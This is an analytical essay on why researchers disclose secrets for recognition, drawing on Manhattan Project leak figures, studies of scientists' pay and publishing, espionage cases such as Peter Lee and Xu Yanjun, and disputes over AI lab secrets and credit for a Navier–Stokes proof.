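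One large secret project did keep a count of careless disclosures. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, investigated talk as well as spying, and the US Department of Energy released the security volume of its official history in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes the main figures:

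- more than 1,500 cases in which classified project information reached unauthorised people
- about 100 suspected espionage cases
- about 200 suspected sabotage cases
- more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion.

So the security staff handled about fifteen cases of leakage for every case of suspected spying. This ratio is the best available support for the view that ordinary people, not spies, account for most disclosures, but it needs careful reading.

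The history counts cases. One passage describes them as transmissions of classified information, and another as investigations of "loose talk" or leakage, which would include false alarms. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that about 1,500 secrets leaked, but the figures can't show that, since several people may have repeated the same secret and some cases may have involved none. One inquiry began in 1943, when Protestant ministers in the American South preached about the enormous energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. The investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

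The history also mentions corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. That figure is not a count of confirmed leaks, since a worker can break a rule about storing documents without disclosing anything.

The espionage figure is also flawed, because it counts suspicions, most of which may have been groundless, and leaves out spies whom nobody suspected. A page of the history that came out later, which the Federation of American Scientists also quotes, praises the skill and ingenuity of the counterintelligence agents. But those agents missed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design and confessed only in 1950. A single spy like Fuchs can do more damage than hundreds of indiscreet conversations, so a ratio of fifteen to one in cases does not measure the ratio of harm.

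The published figures don't divide the loose talk by motive, which matters most for the first premise. The Federation judges that most of the disclosures were inadvertent. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve* reports that some passed between family members. A worker who told his father about the project might have wanted to impress him, or to explain why he had moved to a desert town and couldn't say when he would be home. When investigators traced a violation to an employee, they usually reprimanded him, told him that the Espionage Act might apply and warned him not to do it again, none of which required them to find out why he had talked.

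The result depends heavily on what share of the 1,500 cases were attempts to impress somebody, which nobody knows. If the share was one in fifteen, there were about 100, as many as the suspected espionage cases, but if it was one in a hundred, there were 15. The wartime setting matters too. Many of the project's workers knew little worth repeating, because compartmentalization kept them from learning what the work was for, and they had no prospect of publishing it or taking it to a competitor who would pay them more. An AI researcher usually knows what her work is for and has both temptations.

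### How far the first premise holds

The records support a modest form of the first premise. The desire for recognition contributed to about a quarter of the most recent American espionage cases, and a few people whose cases are well documented, such as Kampiles, took risks that are hard to explain without it. Friends, recruiters and foreign services can exploit that desire, as Kuo did when he offered Bergersen a partnership.

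The prosecuted cases do not support the bold version of the claim. Money was the leading motive in nearly half of them, and recognition in about one in a hundred. Any support would have to come from disclosures that never reached a court. The Manhattan Project's figures on these show that people talked a great deal, but include almost nothing about their motives.

None of these records is about AI companies. Herbig's data end in 2015, and most of her subjects dealt with a foreign government, while an AI researcher who says too much is more likely to be talking to a friend at another laboratory. The researcher also risks being fired rather than spending decades in prison. A motive too weak to make someone spy, such as vanity, might therefore be enough to make a researcher talk. This is a reason to expect more recognition leaks in AI than in the espionage files, though these records cannot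 confirm it.

A company could learn more from its own records if it logged every unauthorised disclosure it discovered, however small, and noted what was disclosed, who heard it, the setting and what the speaker seems to have hoped for. Two people should code the motive independently before they know how much damage followed, because people tend to judge the person responsible more harshly when a leak did more damage. They should code recognition separately from money, career, friendship, concern about safety and plain error, because the categories in the existing studies overlap too much to show how often recognition was the motive.

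Such a log would still miss conversations that nobody reported. An anonymous survey could find some of them by asking staff whether they had ever told an outsider a protected detail, whom they told and why. People may not admit to vanity even anonymously, so the survey should also ask the less embarrassing question of what they have heard from employees of other companies. Prepublication review, which checks papers and talks for protected details before release, is a third source. If reviewers recorded each detail they removed and whether it made the work look more impressive, a company could count attempted leaks as well as successful ones. It would also need the total number of papers and talks, because ten removals would be alarming in twenty drafts but not in two thousand.

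## Why researchers and AI companies gain from disclosure

Papers help researchers get jobs, and a reputation for openness helps companies hire them. These benefits are easier to measure than how often researchers disclose secrets for credit, which is hard to tell from records of past leaks. Most of the evidence concerns disclosures that employers allowed, so it shows that researchers are tempted to disclose secrets but not how many do.

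### Credit for being first

In science, the credit for a discovery, called priority, goes to whoever makes it public first. A researcher who publishes the same result a month later gets much less credit, and one who found it a year earlier but told nobody may get none.

Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe this rule as an incentive to disclose. Once a finding is public, anyone can use it for free, so the scientist cannot make a living by selling it. Her reward is the reputation she earns by making it public. They drew on *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994), which analyzes how scientists reward each other with reputation. The idea owes much to earlier work by the sociologist Robert Merton.

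The rule works well for universities, which usually lose little when their staff publish, but badly for a secure AI project. A researcher whose method for halving training costs is kept secret may get a bonus and her colleagues' admiration, but other employers cannot credit her for work they don't know about.

The need to be first also puts her under time pressure. If FrontierOrg, the invented company in RAND's report, keeps her method secret and a rival publishes the same idea, the rival's researchers get the credit, and she would struggle to prove she had it first. Her incentive to talk is therefore strongest when she suspects that rivals are close to finding the method themselves. The company may lose least from disclosure at that point, but neither she nor the company can be sure how close the rivals are.

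### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to estimate how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries at open and secretive employers can mislead, because the best scientists can often get both high pay and freedom, which hides the trade-off. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person.

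Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first research post after a doctorate at leading universities and medical centres. The main comparison used 164 job offers to 66 people who each had more than one offer. For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication and whether the scientist could continue her existing research.

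Across the whole sample, salary and openness had no clear relationship. But among the offers each person received, science-oriented employers paid about 20% less, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes that explains Stern's study (Williams, 2015). The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs.

Stern's model contains two opposing effects. Scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer, but taking part in open science may also make them more productive, and they can bargain for some of the extra profit. For a scientist of ability γ, the difference in pay between an open employer and a closed one is

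γ(φβ − α)

Here α is the value she places on openness and β is the extra profit that openness brings the employer, both per unit of ability, and φ is the share of that profit she can claim. The open employer pays less when α exceeds φβ. The 20% discount is net of the productivity effect, which raises pay, so the scientists may have valued openness at more than 20%.

The sample is small, covers only biologists, and is more than 20 years old. Open employers may differ from closed ones in ways the survey did not measure. It is also unclear from the discount why the scientists wanted to publish. Williams notes that they may have wanted a public record to help them get a better job later. In that case the discount was an investment, and their wish for recognition would be hard to separate from their wish for money, as it was in many of the espionage cases.

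Other evidence makes it less clear that scientists always give up pay to do science. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) compared pay in universities and industry, and the gap shrank from 28% to 13% after the analysis allowed for differences between the people who choose each career. But these gaps are between whole careers, and rules on publication could explain only part of them.

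An average discount can also hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

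The two had tried out the method in *The Price of Silence*, asking 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

Able researchers tend to want to publish, so a secure project would find it harder to hire them if it recruited only people who don't care about publishing. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, demanded more money to give up publishing. So did those who cared about recognition from their peers, while those who cared more about money demanded less. A laboratory that competes for the most able researchers will therefore probably hire many of the people who most dislike working in secret.

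The questions were hypothetical, and most of the people who answered them had never worked under secrecy. Their answers also aren't direct evidence about leaking. A researcher who accepts a higher salary in return for silence might keep her word for 20 years or start to miss the credit after two.

### What a conference paper does for a career

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched conference papers, the main form of publication in computer science, to the online career profiles of about 150,000 researchers. Three years after finishing their PhDs, about 5% of the researchers who graduated in 2005 worked at one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), compared with 11% of those who graduated in 2020.

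Researchers at other companies who had published an AI paper in a given year were about twice as likely as those who hadn't to move to one of the six companies by the next year. This doesn't prove that the papers helped, because ambitious and talented people may both publish more and get better jobs.

Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public every submission, its referees' scores and the decision. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared how the careers of accepted and rejected authors changed afterwards. To correct for initial differences between the two groups, they gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their referees' scores, education, previous jobs and earlier publications.

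This comparison is reasonable partly because luck affects which papers are accepted. Decisions on papers with middling scores are hard to predict, and Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

The study concludes that having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The simplest comparison, without weighting, showed an increase of 2.4 points, about half the rate at which rejected authors moved. The gain was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points after three years. Within that group, the gain lasted only for men, while women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track university post.

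The weighting can correct only for differences that the data record. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored an average of 0.38 points higher than rejected ones on a ten-point scale, so some of the effect may come from better work. The six companies also do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the papers predate the rise of large language models.

ICLR releases rejected papers too, so authors in both groups had disclosed their work. The study therefore measures the value of the conference's approval, not what the authors would have lost by keeping their results secret. An engineer who describes a secret method to a stranger over dinner reveals as much as an author does, but no referee vouches for her. She gains only if the stranger believes her and can help her. A research manager at a rival company can judge the idea himself and might well be able to help.

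Five years after researchers moved to the six companies, their annual output of papers had fallen by about 57% relative to that of people who took tenure-track jobs, and their output of AI papers by about 46%. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that around 1,050 AI papers a year go unwritten or unpublished because of these moves. They treat this number cautiously because some researchers may have published unusually fast beforehand to get hired. Secrecy is also only one possible reason for the fall, since people in companies spend time on products. Employers had not stopped the researchers from publishing, since those who moved became relatively more likely to produce highly cited AI papers.

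A researcher can get into a leading company because of her papers and then publish much less once she works there. Her next employer may want to see her public record, so if her best work is secret, she has a reason to hint at it.

### How openness helps companies recruit

Companies have their own reason to allow disclosure because they want to hire these researchers. Apple once banned its AI researchers from publishing, to protect anything that might go into future products. 9to5Mac (2015) relayed a Bloomberg report in which academics blamed this secrecy for Apple's trouble hiring. "The really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment," said Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

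In December 2016, Apple changed its policy to let its AI researchers publish. Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, announced the change at NeurIPS in Barcelona with a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes," as quoted in Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016). He said the goal was to attract and retain talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). Later that month, Fortune (2016) reported on Apple's first AI paper, which was about using artificial images to teach computers to see.

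The decision is good evidence that Apple's managers thought secrecy was losing them recruits. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the reports give no hiring figures from before or after the change. The critics also had an interest in the outcome, since academics benefit from reading Apple's research.

Openness can impress customers as well as recruits. For *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) interviewed Nicolas Chapados, who then headed a 55-person AI research group at ServiceNow, a business software company. The group's work helps convince potential customers and employees that the company is serious about AI. But ServiceNow is less likely to publish techniques it is currently building into products, and when it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data.

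Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, argues that a closed model gives a company only a brief lead because competitors catch up anyway. The lasting advantage, in his view, is a team whose members build up know-how as they work together. He therefore thinks a company loses nothing by releasing its code and papers, and that its engineers enjoy seeing other people follow them. He calls giving work away "an additional honour" (quoted in UTS, 2025) and says it makes a company culturally attractive. He also says, in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, that the best people come to solve the world's hardest problems, so openness is only part of the attraction.

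Liang's argument depends on how much of an AI company's skill is tacit knowledge, which papers cannot fully convey. It also suited DeepSeek, which was trying to catch up with American laboratories and so had less of a lead to protect. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, provided all of DeepSeek's funding, so the company had no outside investors to satisfy.

By July 2026, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding, from investors including Tencent and Liang, according to a Tencent Tech report relayed in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Liang still argued for openness in a talk with investors that May, explaining why he thinks open models can help businesses, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*.

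DeepSeek's papers are authorised publicity, so they are not leaks. But they may make secrecy harder to bear for engineers at closed laboratories, who can see DeepSeek's researchers get public credit for work much like their own.

### Whether high pay has replaced publication

Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how large technology companies attracted academics for about a decade with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

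These companies have kept hiring, which suggests that many researchers will accept money instead of publishing papers. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research by Akcigit and others that used US census data and found that the average earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers have grown significantly since the 2010s. If Stern's 20% discount applied to AI, a secretive employer would have to pay a quarter more than an open one to make up for the lost freedom, which companies that spend billions of dollars on chips can afford.

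But researchers might also join for reasons besides pay, such as the computing power or the chance to work on the most advanced models. Companies also still offer some opportunity to publish. Anthropic told Albergotti that it still intended to publish all its safety research, although it was holding back findings about how to make models more capable. The surveys of what scientists would accept in return for silence all predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how much a typical AI researcher would now demand.

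Researchers may still want credit even if they now choose jobs for the money rather than the chance to publish. High pay gives them more to lose if their employer dismisses them, but it also makes a reputation more valuable, because companies can bid for a researcher only if they know how good she is.

### An insider's decision

Employers and researchers can therefore want different things from the same result. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse this conflict mathematically. A much simpler rule is enough to illustrate the insider's side of it. She discloses a secret when

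expected gain in standing > chance of being caught × penalty

The project's loss does not appear in the rule, because somebody else bears it.

Suppose a FrontierOrg engineer is having dinner with a manager from another company. All the figures here are made up. She thinks describing the secret recipe would raise her chance of a better job by two percentage points, and that the job would be worth an extra $500,000 to her, so her expected gain is $10,000. If FrontierOrg found out, she would lose her job, which would cost her $600,000, but she puts the chance of that at only 1%. Her expected penalty is $6,000, so she talks. FrontierOrg's expected loss is $20 million, 2,000 times her expected gain.

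The obvious objection is that employees do care about their company's loss. Many own shares in it, and many are loyal to their colleagues. Suppose the engineer owns 0.01% of FrontierOrg, so that she bears that fraction of any loss:

| Made-up case | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Her share of the company's loss | Does she talk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shares, 1% chance of being caught | $10,000 | $6,000 | $0 | Yes |
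| No shares, 2% chance of being caught | $10,000 | $12,000 | $0 | No |
| Shares, company loses $20 million | $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Shares, company loses $200 million | $10,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 | No |

With these numbers, her shares would keep her quiet only about secrets worth more than $40 million to the company. Shared ownership therefore protects the most valuable secrets best, if she knows which ones they are. A founder with 10% of the company would lose $2 million from the $20 million leak, and would have a far stronger reason to be careful.

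Loyalty works in a similar way. In the case where the company loses $20 million, another $2,000 of reluctance would stop the engineer from talking. She would have it if she minded FrontierOrg losing $100 as much as losing a cent herself. Most people who like their colleagues probably care at least that much, which may be why so many researchers keep secrets they could profitably share.

Owning shares and feeling loyal to a company don't reliably stop employees from disclosing its secrets. Shares can even encourage disclosure, if an employee expects an impressive detail to raise the company's value. Loyalty can too, when an engineer says too much to a job candidate she wants to hire. Hardly anyone weighs the gains and losses of disclosure during a conversation over dinner. If an engineer doesn't realise that a method is secret, she will see no penalty or loss to weigh against the pleasure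 of explaining it. If she has already decided to resign, the threat of dismissal means little to her, although she may still own shares and care about the colleagues she is leaving.

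## Leaks through talks, papers and conversation

An employer can approve every slide in a talk and still lose a secret, because the audience also learns from the speaker's choice of topic, her answers to questions and what she says at dinner. At least one foreign intelligence service has invited people to lecture for this reason. But in the three cases from nuclear weapons research and aviation described here, it is hard to establish that the desire for recognition was the motive. The evidence from AI consists of one insider's testimony and a public quarrel over credit for a mathematical proof.

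### How an approved talk leaks

Suppose a FrontierOrg engineer wants to give a conference talk on how her team selects training data. As before, the core of the company's secret recipe is to put the hardest data last. Reviewers delete every mention of this ordering from the talk and approve the rest.

The talk's topic alone gives competitors a clue, because the conference publishes the title and a summary weeks ahead. Competitors can see that one of FrontierOrg's best engineers has been working on training data, and they might reasonably move some of their own people to the subject. Changing the slides would not prevent this, so the company would have to choose a less interesting topic or not send her.

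Speakers can also leak a secret through numbers given in separate talks. One speaker's slide shows that FrontierOrg trained its new model on 2,000 chips for 30 days. A year earlier, a colleague told another conference that the previous model, which had the same score on a public test, needed 4,000 of the same chips for 30 days. Neither number is secret, but anyone who has both can work out that the company halved the compute it needed to reach that score, from 120,000 chip-days to 60,000. A reviewer who reads one talk at a time would probably miss this.

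American intelligence officials think China collects technical information in much the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, these officials describe a "mosaic" approach, in which many people each gather small pieces and someone in China puts them together.

Secrets in pictures are also easy to overlook. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains letters in which the physicists Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder argued over whether the principle of the hydrogen bomb was still a secret. Bethe thought an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the bomb, was "entirely clean". Kidder, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, agreed about the text but pointed out that the diagrams showed the bomb's two stages in separate places, a detail that the official guide listed as secret. Bethe, one of the best-qualified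 reviewers in the world, wrote back that Kidder was right.

Answers to questions are harder to prepare than slides. An audience member asks the FrontierOrg engineer whether her team tried removing short documents, and she says it made no difference. He asks about removing duplicates, and she says it helped a little. When he asks about sorting the data by difficulty, she says she can't comment. He now has a good idea that the secret involves sorting. To avoid this, she would have to refuse all questions about how the data was prepared, including the harmless ones.

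In 1977, at a research institute near Munich, the German physicist Richard Sigel asked Kidder a question of this kind. Sigel described a method of compressing fusion fuel, said he knew that the Americans classified it, and asked whether the German programme should concentrate on it or avoid it. Either answer would have been informative. Kidder said he could not comment on Sigel's speculations, and advised the Germans to study how laser light affects a wide range of materials "without prejudice".

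An engineer talking over dinner has no approved slides to follow. The other guests are describing their own unfinished work, and she will seem dull or unfriendly if she offers nothing in return. A podcast interview can be just as relaxed, but it leaves a recording that every competitor can search.

### Elicitation

Elicitation works because the person doing it rarely asks for the secret. Someone who wanted FrontierOrg's recipe could try several approaches on the engineer:

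- He praises her last paper and asks how she thought of the idea.
- He says confidently that the order of the training data makes no difference, and waits for her to correct him.
- He describes a problem in his own project, which may be invented, and hopes she will offer something in exchange.
- He talks as if he already knew the recipe, so that she feels free to discuss the details.
- He guesses that her method saved between 10% and 60%, and she says the true figure is near the top of that range.

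Researchers are vulnerable to all of this because good colleagues behave the same way. They are trained to explain their reasoning and correct mistakes, and conferences exist partly so that strangers can ask them questions. Most people who ask are honest. A researcher who treated every curious stranger as a spy would lose many useful conversations, and perhaps some job offers.

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible even for a lone amateur. Someone who might struggle to break into a company's servers can still buy a conference ticket. He mainly needs to know the field well enough to ask good questions and understand the answers.

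### Leonid Rudakov's American lectures

Leonid Rudakov, a physicist at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, volunteered information without anyone having to elicit it. In 1976 he lectured at several American laboratories about inertial confinement fusion, which tries to release energy by squeezing a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. His group used electron beams to supply the energy for compression.

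Large laboratories had publicly discussed only designs in which the beams struck the pellet directly, according to a magazine article that Kidder later sent to Bethe. Rudakov told his audiences that his group converted the beams' energy into X-rays, which compressed the fuel. American weapons scientists already knew this method, called radiation implosion, because hydrogen bombs use it, but they could not discuss it with anyone who lacked a security clearance.

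The leaked secret was a principle, and the man who disclosed it had not learned it from the Americans. *Science* reported that October that, after he left, officials in Washington had telephoned the laboratories and asked them not to publicise his lecture or comment on its importance. The calls may have made things worse, since the magazine's readers now knew that the United States considered the information sensitive. The article also connected the research with hydrogen bombs.

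Scientists in other countries were soon writing and talking about the idea. A 1977 report from Osaka University cited Rudakov's paper and analysed how X-rays drive such a process. Sigel spoke with Kidder the same year. But Livermore's classification officer, who reported that conversation to Washington, wrote that he had been hearing anecdotes for several years about uncleared scientists who understood the advantages of radiation implosion. Some of them may have worked it out without Rudakov's help.

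Bethe and Kidder disagreed about how much a foreign weapons programme could have learned. One magazine had described the X-ray method and *Science* had mentioned bombs, but neither had done both. Bethe thought that a reader would have to be "very astute" to combine them, and that the most creative scientists seldom read such magazines. Kidder replied that a government that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb would have a competent team search everything published on fusion, and the team would certainly compare the articles. He added that the *Science* article directed readers to Rudakov's own paper. In his last note, Bethe conceded the point about the *Science* article but still disagreed with Kidder about why France had taken so long to build its bomb.

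Kidder's argument is the stronger one for a secret that a state badly wants. (Morland is not a neutral editor of the letters. The government had gone to court to stop a magazine from publishing his own article on the hydrogen bomb, and Kidder was the magazine's main witness.)

The United States kept its secrecy rules long after Rudakov's visit. The Energy Department did not decide to declassify parts of Livermore's laser fusion work until December 1993, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported. The visit made officials worry that the Soviet Union was ahead, which strengthened the case for the electron-beam programme at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico that was competing with the laser groups for funds.

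Rudakov had reasons to want credit, since his group and Sandia's were rivals. Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977) gives their competing claims. Both groups reported that electron beams had produced fusion neutrons, Rudakov's about a year earlier, but Sandia's Gerold Yonas believed his own group was the first to use a technique that needed less power. This doesn't establish why Rudakov spoke. His group also described the X-ray method in a Soviet physics journal in August 1976, so the Soviet authorities had probably approved the disclosure. If so, it was authorised publicity, not a recognition leak. The Americans lost control of their secret because a competitor had found the same thing and had no reason to keep it quiet.

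### Peter Lee's hotel rooms and lectures

Peter Lee, a Taiwan-born American physicist, disclosed much more specific information about the same field. He was working at Los Alamos when he visited China in the winter of 1984–85. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001) describes what he later confessed to the FBI.

On January 9, 1985, Lee met Chen Nengkuan, a scientist from the academy that runs China's nuclear weapons programme, in a Beijing hotel room. Chen said he had classified questions, and that Lee could answer them by nodding or shaking his head. He drew a hohlraum, a small cavity in which laser energy becomes X-rays that compress fusion fuel. Lee answered the questions even though he knew the answers were classified.

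Someone who knows what to ask can learn a lot from a nod. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten honest answers can identify one design out of 1,024. A person without Chen's training could not have devised such questions, so an expert at dinner poses a much greater risk than an ordinary spy.

The next day, Chen took Lee to another hotel, where a group of the academy's scientists was waiting. Lee had only nodded the day before, but now he answered questions for two hours and drew several hohlraums. He also discussed problems in the American nuclear testing programme.

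Lee returned in May 1997, when he was working for TRW, a defence contractor. He told the company the trip was a holiday, but an institute within the same academy hosted him. In Beijing, he lectured to nearly 30 leading scientists about an American and British project that used radar to study the ocean's surface, partly in the hope of detecting submarines. When someone asked how the work applied to submarine hunting, Lee showed an image of a ship's wake that he had brought from the United States. He then drew a graph and explained where to filter the data so that a wake would stand out. His hosts kept the graphs and brought them to his second lecture, in another city.

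After the trip, Lee wrote on a company form that no foreigner had asked him for technical information. The FBI, which had been investigating him for years, questioned him that summer, and in October he failed a lie-detector test and confessed on video. He pleaded guilty to trying to pass on defence information in 1985 and to lying about the 1997 trip. Prosecutors never charged him over the 1997 lectures. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

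Experts and officials disagreed about the damage. Energy Department specialists concluded that the 1985 disclosures had given China's weapons programme "significant material assistance". A Justice Department lawyer on the case questioned their significance, because the government had since declassified the information Lee admitted disclosing. The former technical leader of the radar project thought Lee's 1997 lectures had revealed the project's most important achievement up to 1995. But the Navy was reluctant to support a prosecution, and the Defense Department compiled a long list of similar material that was already public. The committee responded that two classified memos showed Lee had gone beyond that material. Senator Arlen Specter, who led the inquiry, believed the sentence was far too light, and the report argues the same.

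Shortly before Lee's sentencing, seven Chinese physicists sent newspapers a letter denying that he had discussed anything classified. The Los Angeles Times article *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* described the letter as an apparently government-orchestrated effort. The physicists' denial carries little weight because Lee himself confessed.

The disagreement arose partly because Lee disclosed the secrets aloud. A stolen document has a classification stamp, but officials must reconstruct a conversation before they can assess it. The people who assessed the 1997 lectures for the Navy did not know the details of Lee's confession. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it learned that an engineer had revealed too much at a conference, and it would seldom have a recording.

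Lee admitted that he had intended to help the Chinese, so he was a spy and his case doesn't meet the definition of a recognition leak, however much he enjoyed the attention of the eminent scientists who had gathered to hear him. His hosts' methods would work equally well on someone with no such intention.

### Xu Yanjun's invitations

Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer in China's Ministry of State Security, used such methods systematically. From 2013 to 2018, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China. According to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling in his case, *United States v. Xu* (2024), Xu used a false name and often posed as a director of a provincial science association. Before a visit, he told Chinese aviation experts what technology he wanted. They then met the guest, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and what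 to ask for next.

The lecture also gave Xu access to his guests' computers. Officers copied or hacked them in the hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. A speaker who revealed nothing on stage or over dinner could therefore still have every file on her laptop stolen.

In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, received an invitation through LinkedIn to speak at an aeronautics university in Nanjing. He specialised in composite fan blades, which GE used in its jet engines and competitors had not managed to copy. The university would pay his travel costs, and he was already planning to visit his family in China.

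Zheng told his host that an agreement would restrict him from discussing his work or sharing GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five of its confidential training documents to his personal computer without permission. In China, his host introduced him to Xu and, after the talk, gave him $3,500 for the presentation and his travel. Xu said he was welcome to speak there again.

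The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. Xu's requests then became steadily more specific:

- In January 2018, he asked for information about system specifications and the design process. With GE's agreement, Zheng's account sent him a two-page company document.
- In February, he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer.
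- Before a planned meeting in Europe, he asked Zheng to bring the computer itself.

Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

GE's loss is harder to determine. The jury convicted Xu of attempting to steal the fan-blade technology, not of stealing it. He had told Zheng that the files already provided contained "pretty good stuff", but by then the FBI was directing Zheng's messages. The trial judge estimated the loss Xu intended at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese engine would have taken 1% of GE's business for a single year.

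An invitation to speak flatters an engineer, but Zheng also received money and a paid trip to see his family, so we can't tell from his case which of these persuaded him. Such invitations can also be genuine at first. Arthur Gau, an aerospace engineer in Phoenix, had made several trips to speak at the same university at the invitation of the head of a helicopter laboratory. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Spy Wanted GE’s Secrets, But the US Got China’s Instead* (2022) reports that, over time, he heard more from a man with a vague administrative job there instead. A speaker might notice a change like this, particularly if the new contact knows little about the subject but is generous with expenses.

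### What people say at San Francisco parties

The best-known claim about loose talk in AI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak. In Situational Awareness (2024), an essay about the future of AI, he argued that stealing the leading laboratories' algorithmic secrets did not require an elaborate operation: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows." He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that the laboratories had almost no background checks or internal barriers.

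Aschenbrenner had worked at one of these laboratories, so he was better able than an outsider to recognise a real secret if he heard one at a party. But he names no party, speaker or technique, and "any" party is surely an exaggeration. He may have left out the details to avoid spreading the secrets further. He was also trying to persuade readers that AI projects need security on a scale that only governments can provide, and a vivid example helps that argument.

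He also mentions articles and rumours that supposedly contained extensive details of the laboratories' methods. Some of the rumours were probably wrong, and a guest at a party might be unable to tell which.

His essay predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Open models, many of them Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by only a few months. That gap alone cannot confirm his prediction, because it could result either from leaked secrets or from Chinese researchers being good at reading published papers and inventing their own methods.

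Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI companies with trading firms suggests that leaks at parties are avoidable. Several people told him that they could destroy their trading firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet such firms keep their secrets. He thinks AI companies could do the same, because perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough. Traders may find it easier to stay silent, though, because they can prove their ability by making money, while an AI researcher's reputation depends more on other people knowing what she discovered.

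Former employees could give better testimony without doing much harm, because many of the secrets people discussed in 2023 must now be public or obsolete. If several of them independently named the same techniques they had heard about at the time, and their old employers confirmed that these had been secret, the claim would be much stronger.

### Who found the Navier–Stokes method

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

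The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

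The two sides do not flatly contradict each other. Someone can hear about a piece of work, or even about its main idea, without seeing it. At least four explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI heard only that the two were making progress | Messages about their progress from before the company chose the problem |
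| OpenAI heard what the method was | Instructions that directed the agents to the method from the start |
| Buckmaster's prompts reached the model | Records showing that they were in its training data |
| The agents found the method themselves | Logs in which it emerges after other attempts fail |

The proof cannot settle the question, because it would be equally correct whoever had the idea. The speed of the work doesn't help much either. A human team that published a similar proof within days of hearing about Buckmaster's would look suspicious, but AI agents can find a proof in 88 hours.

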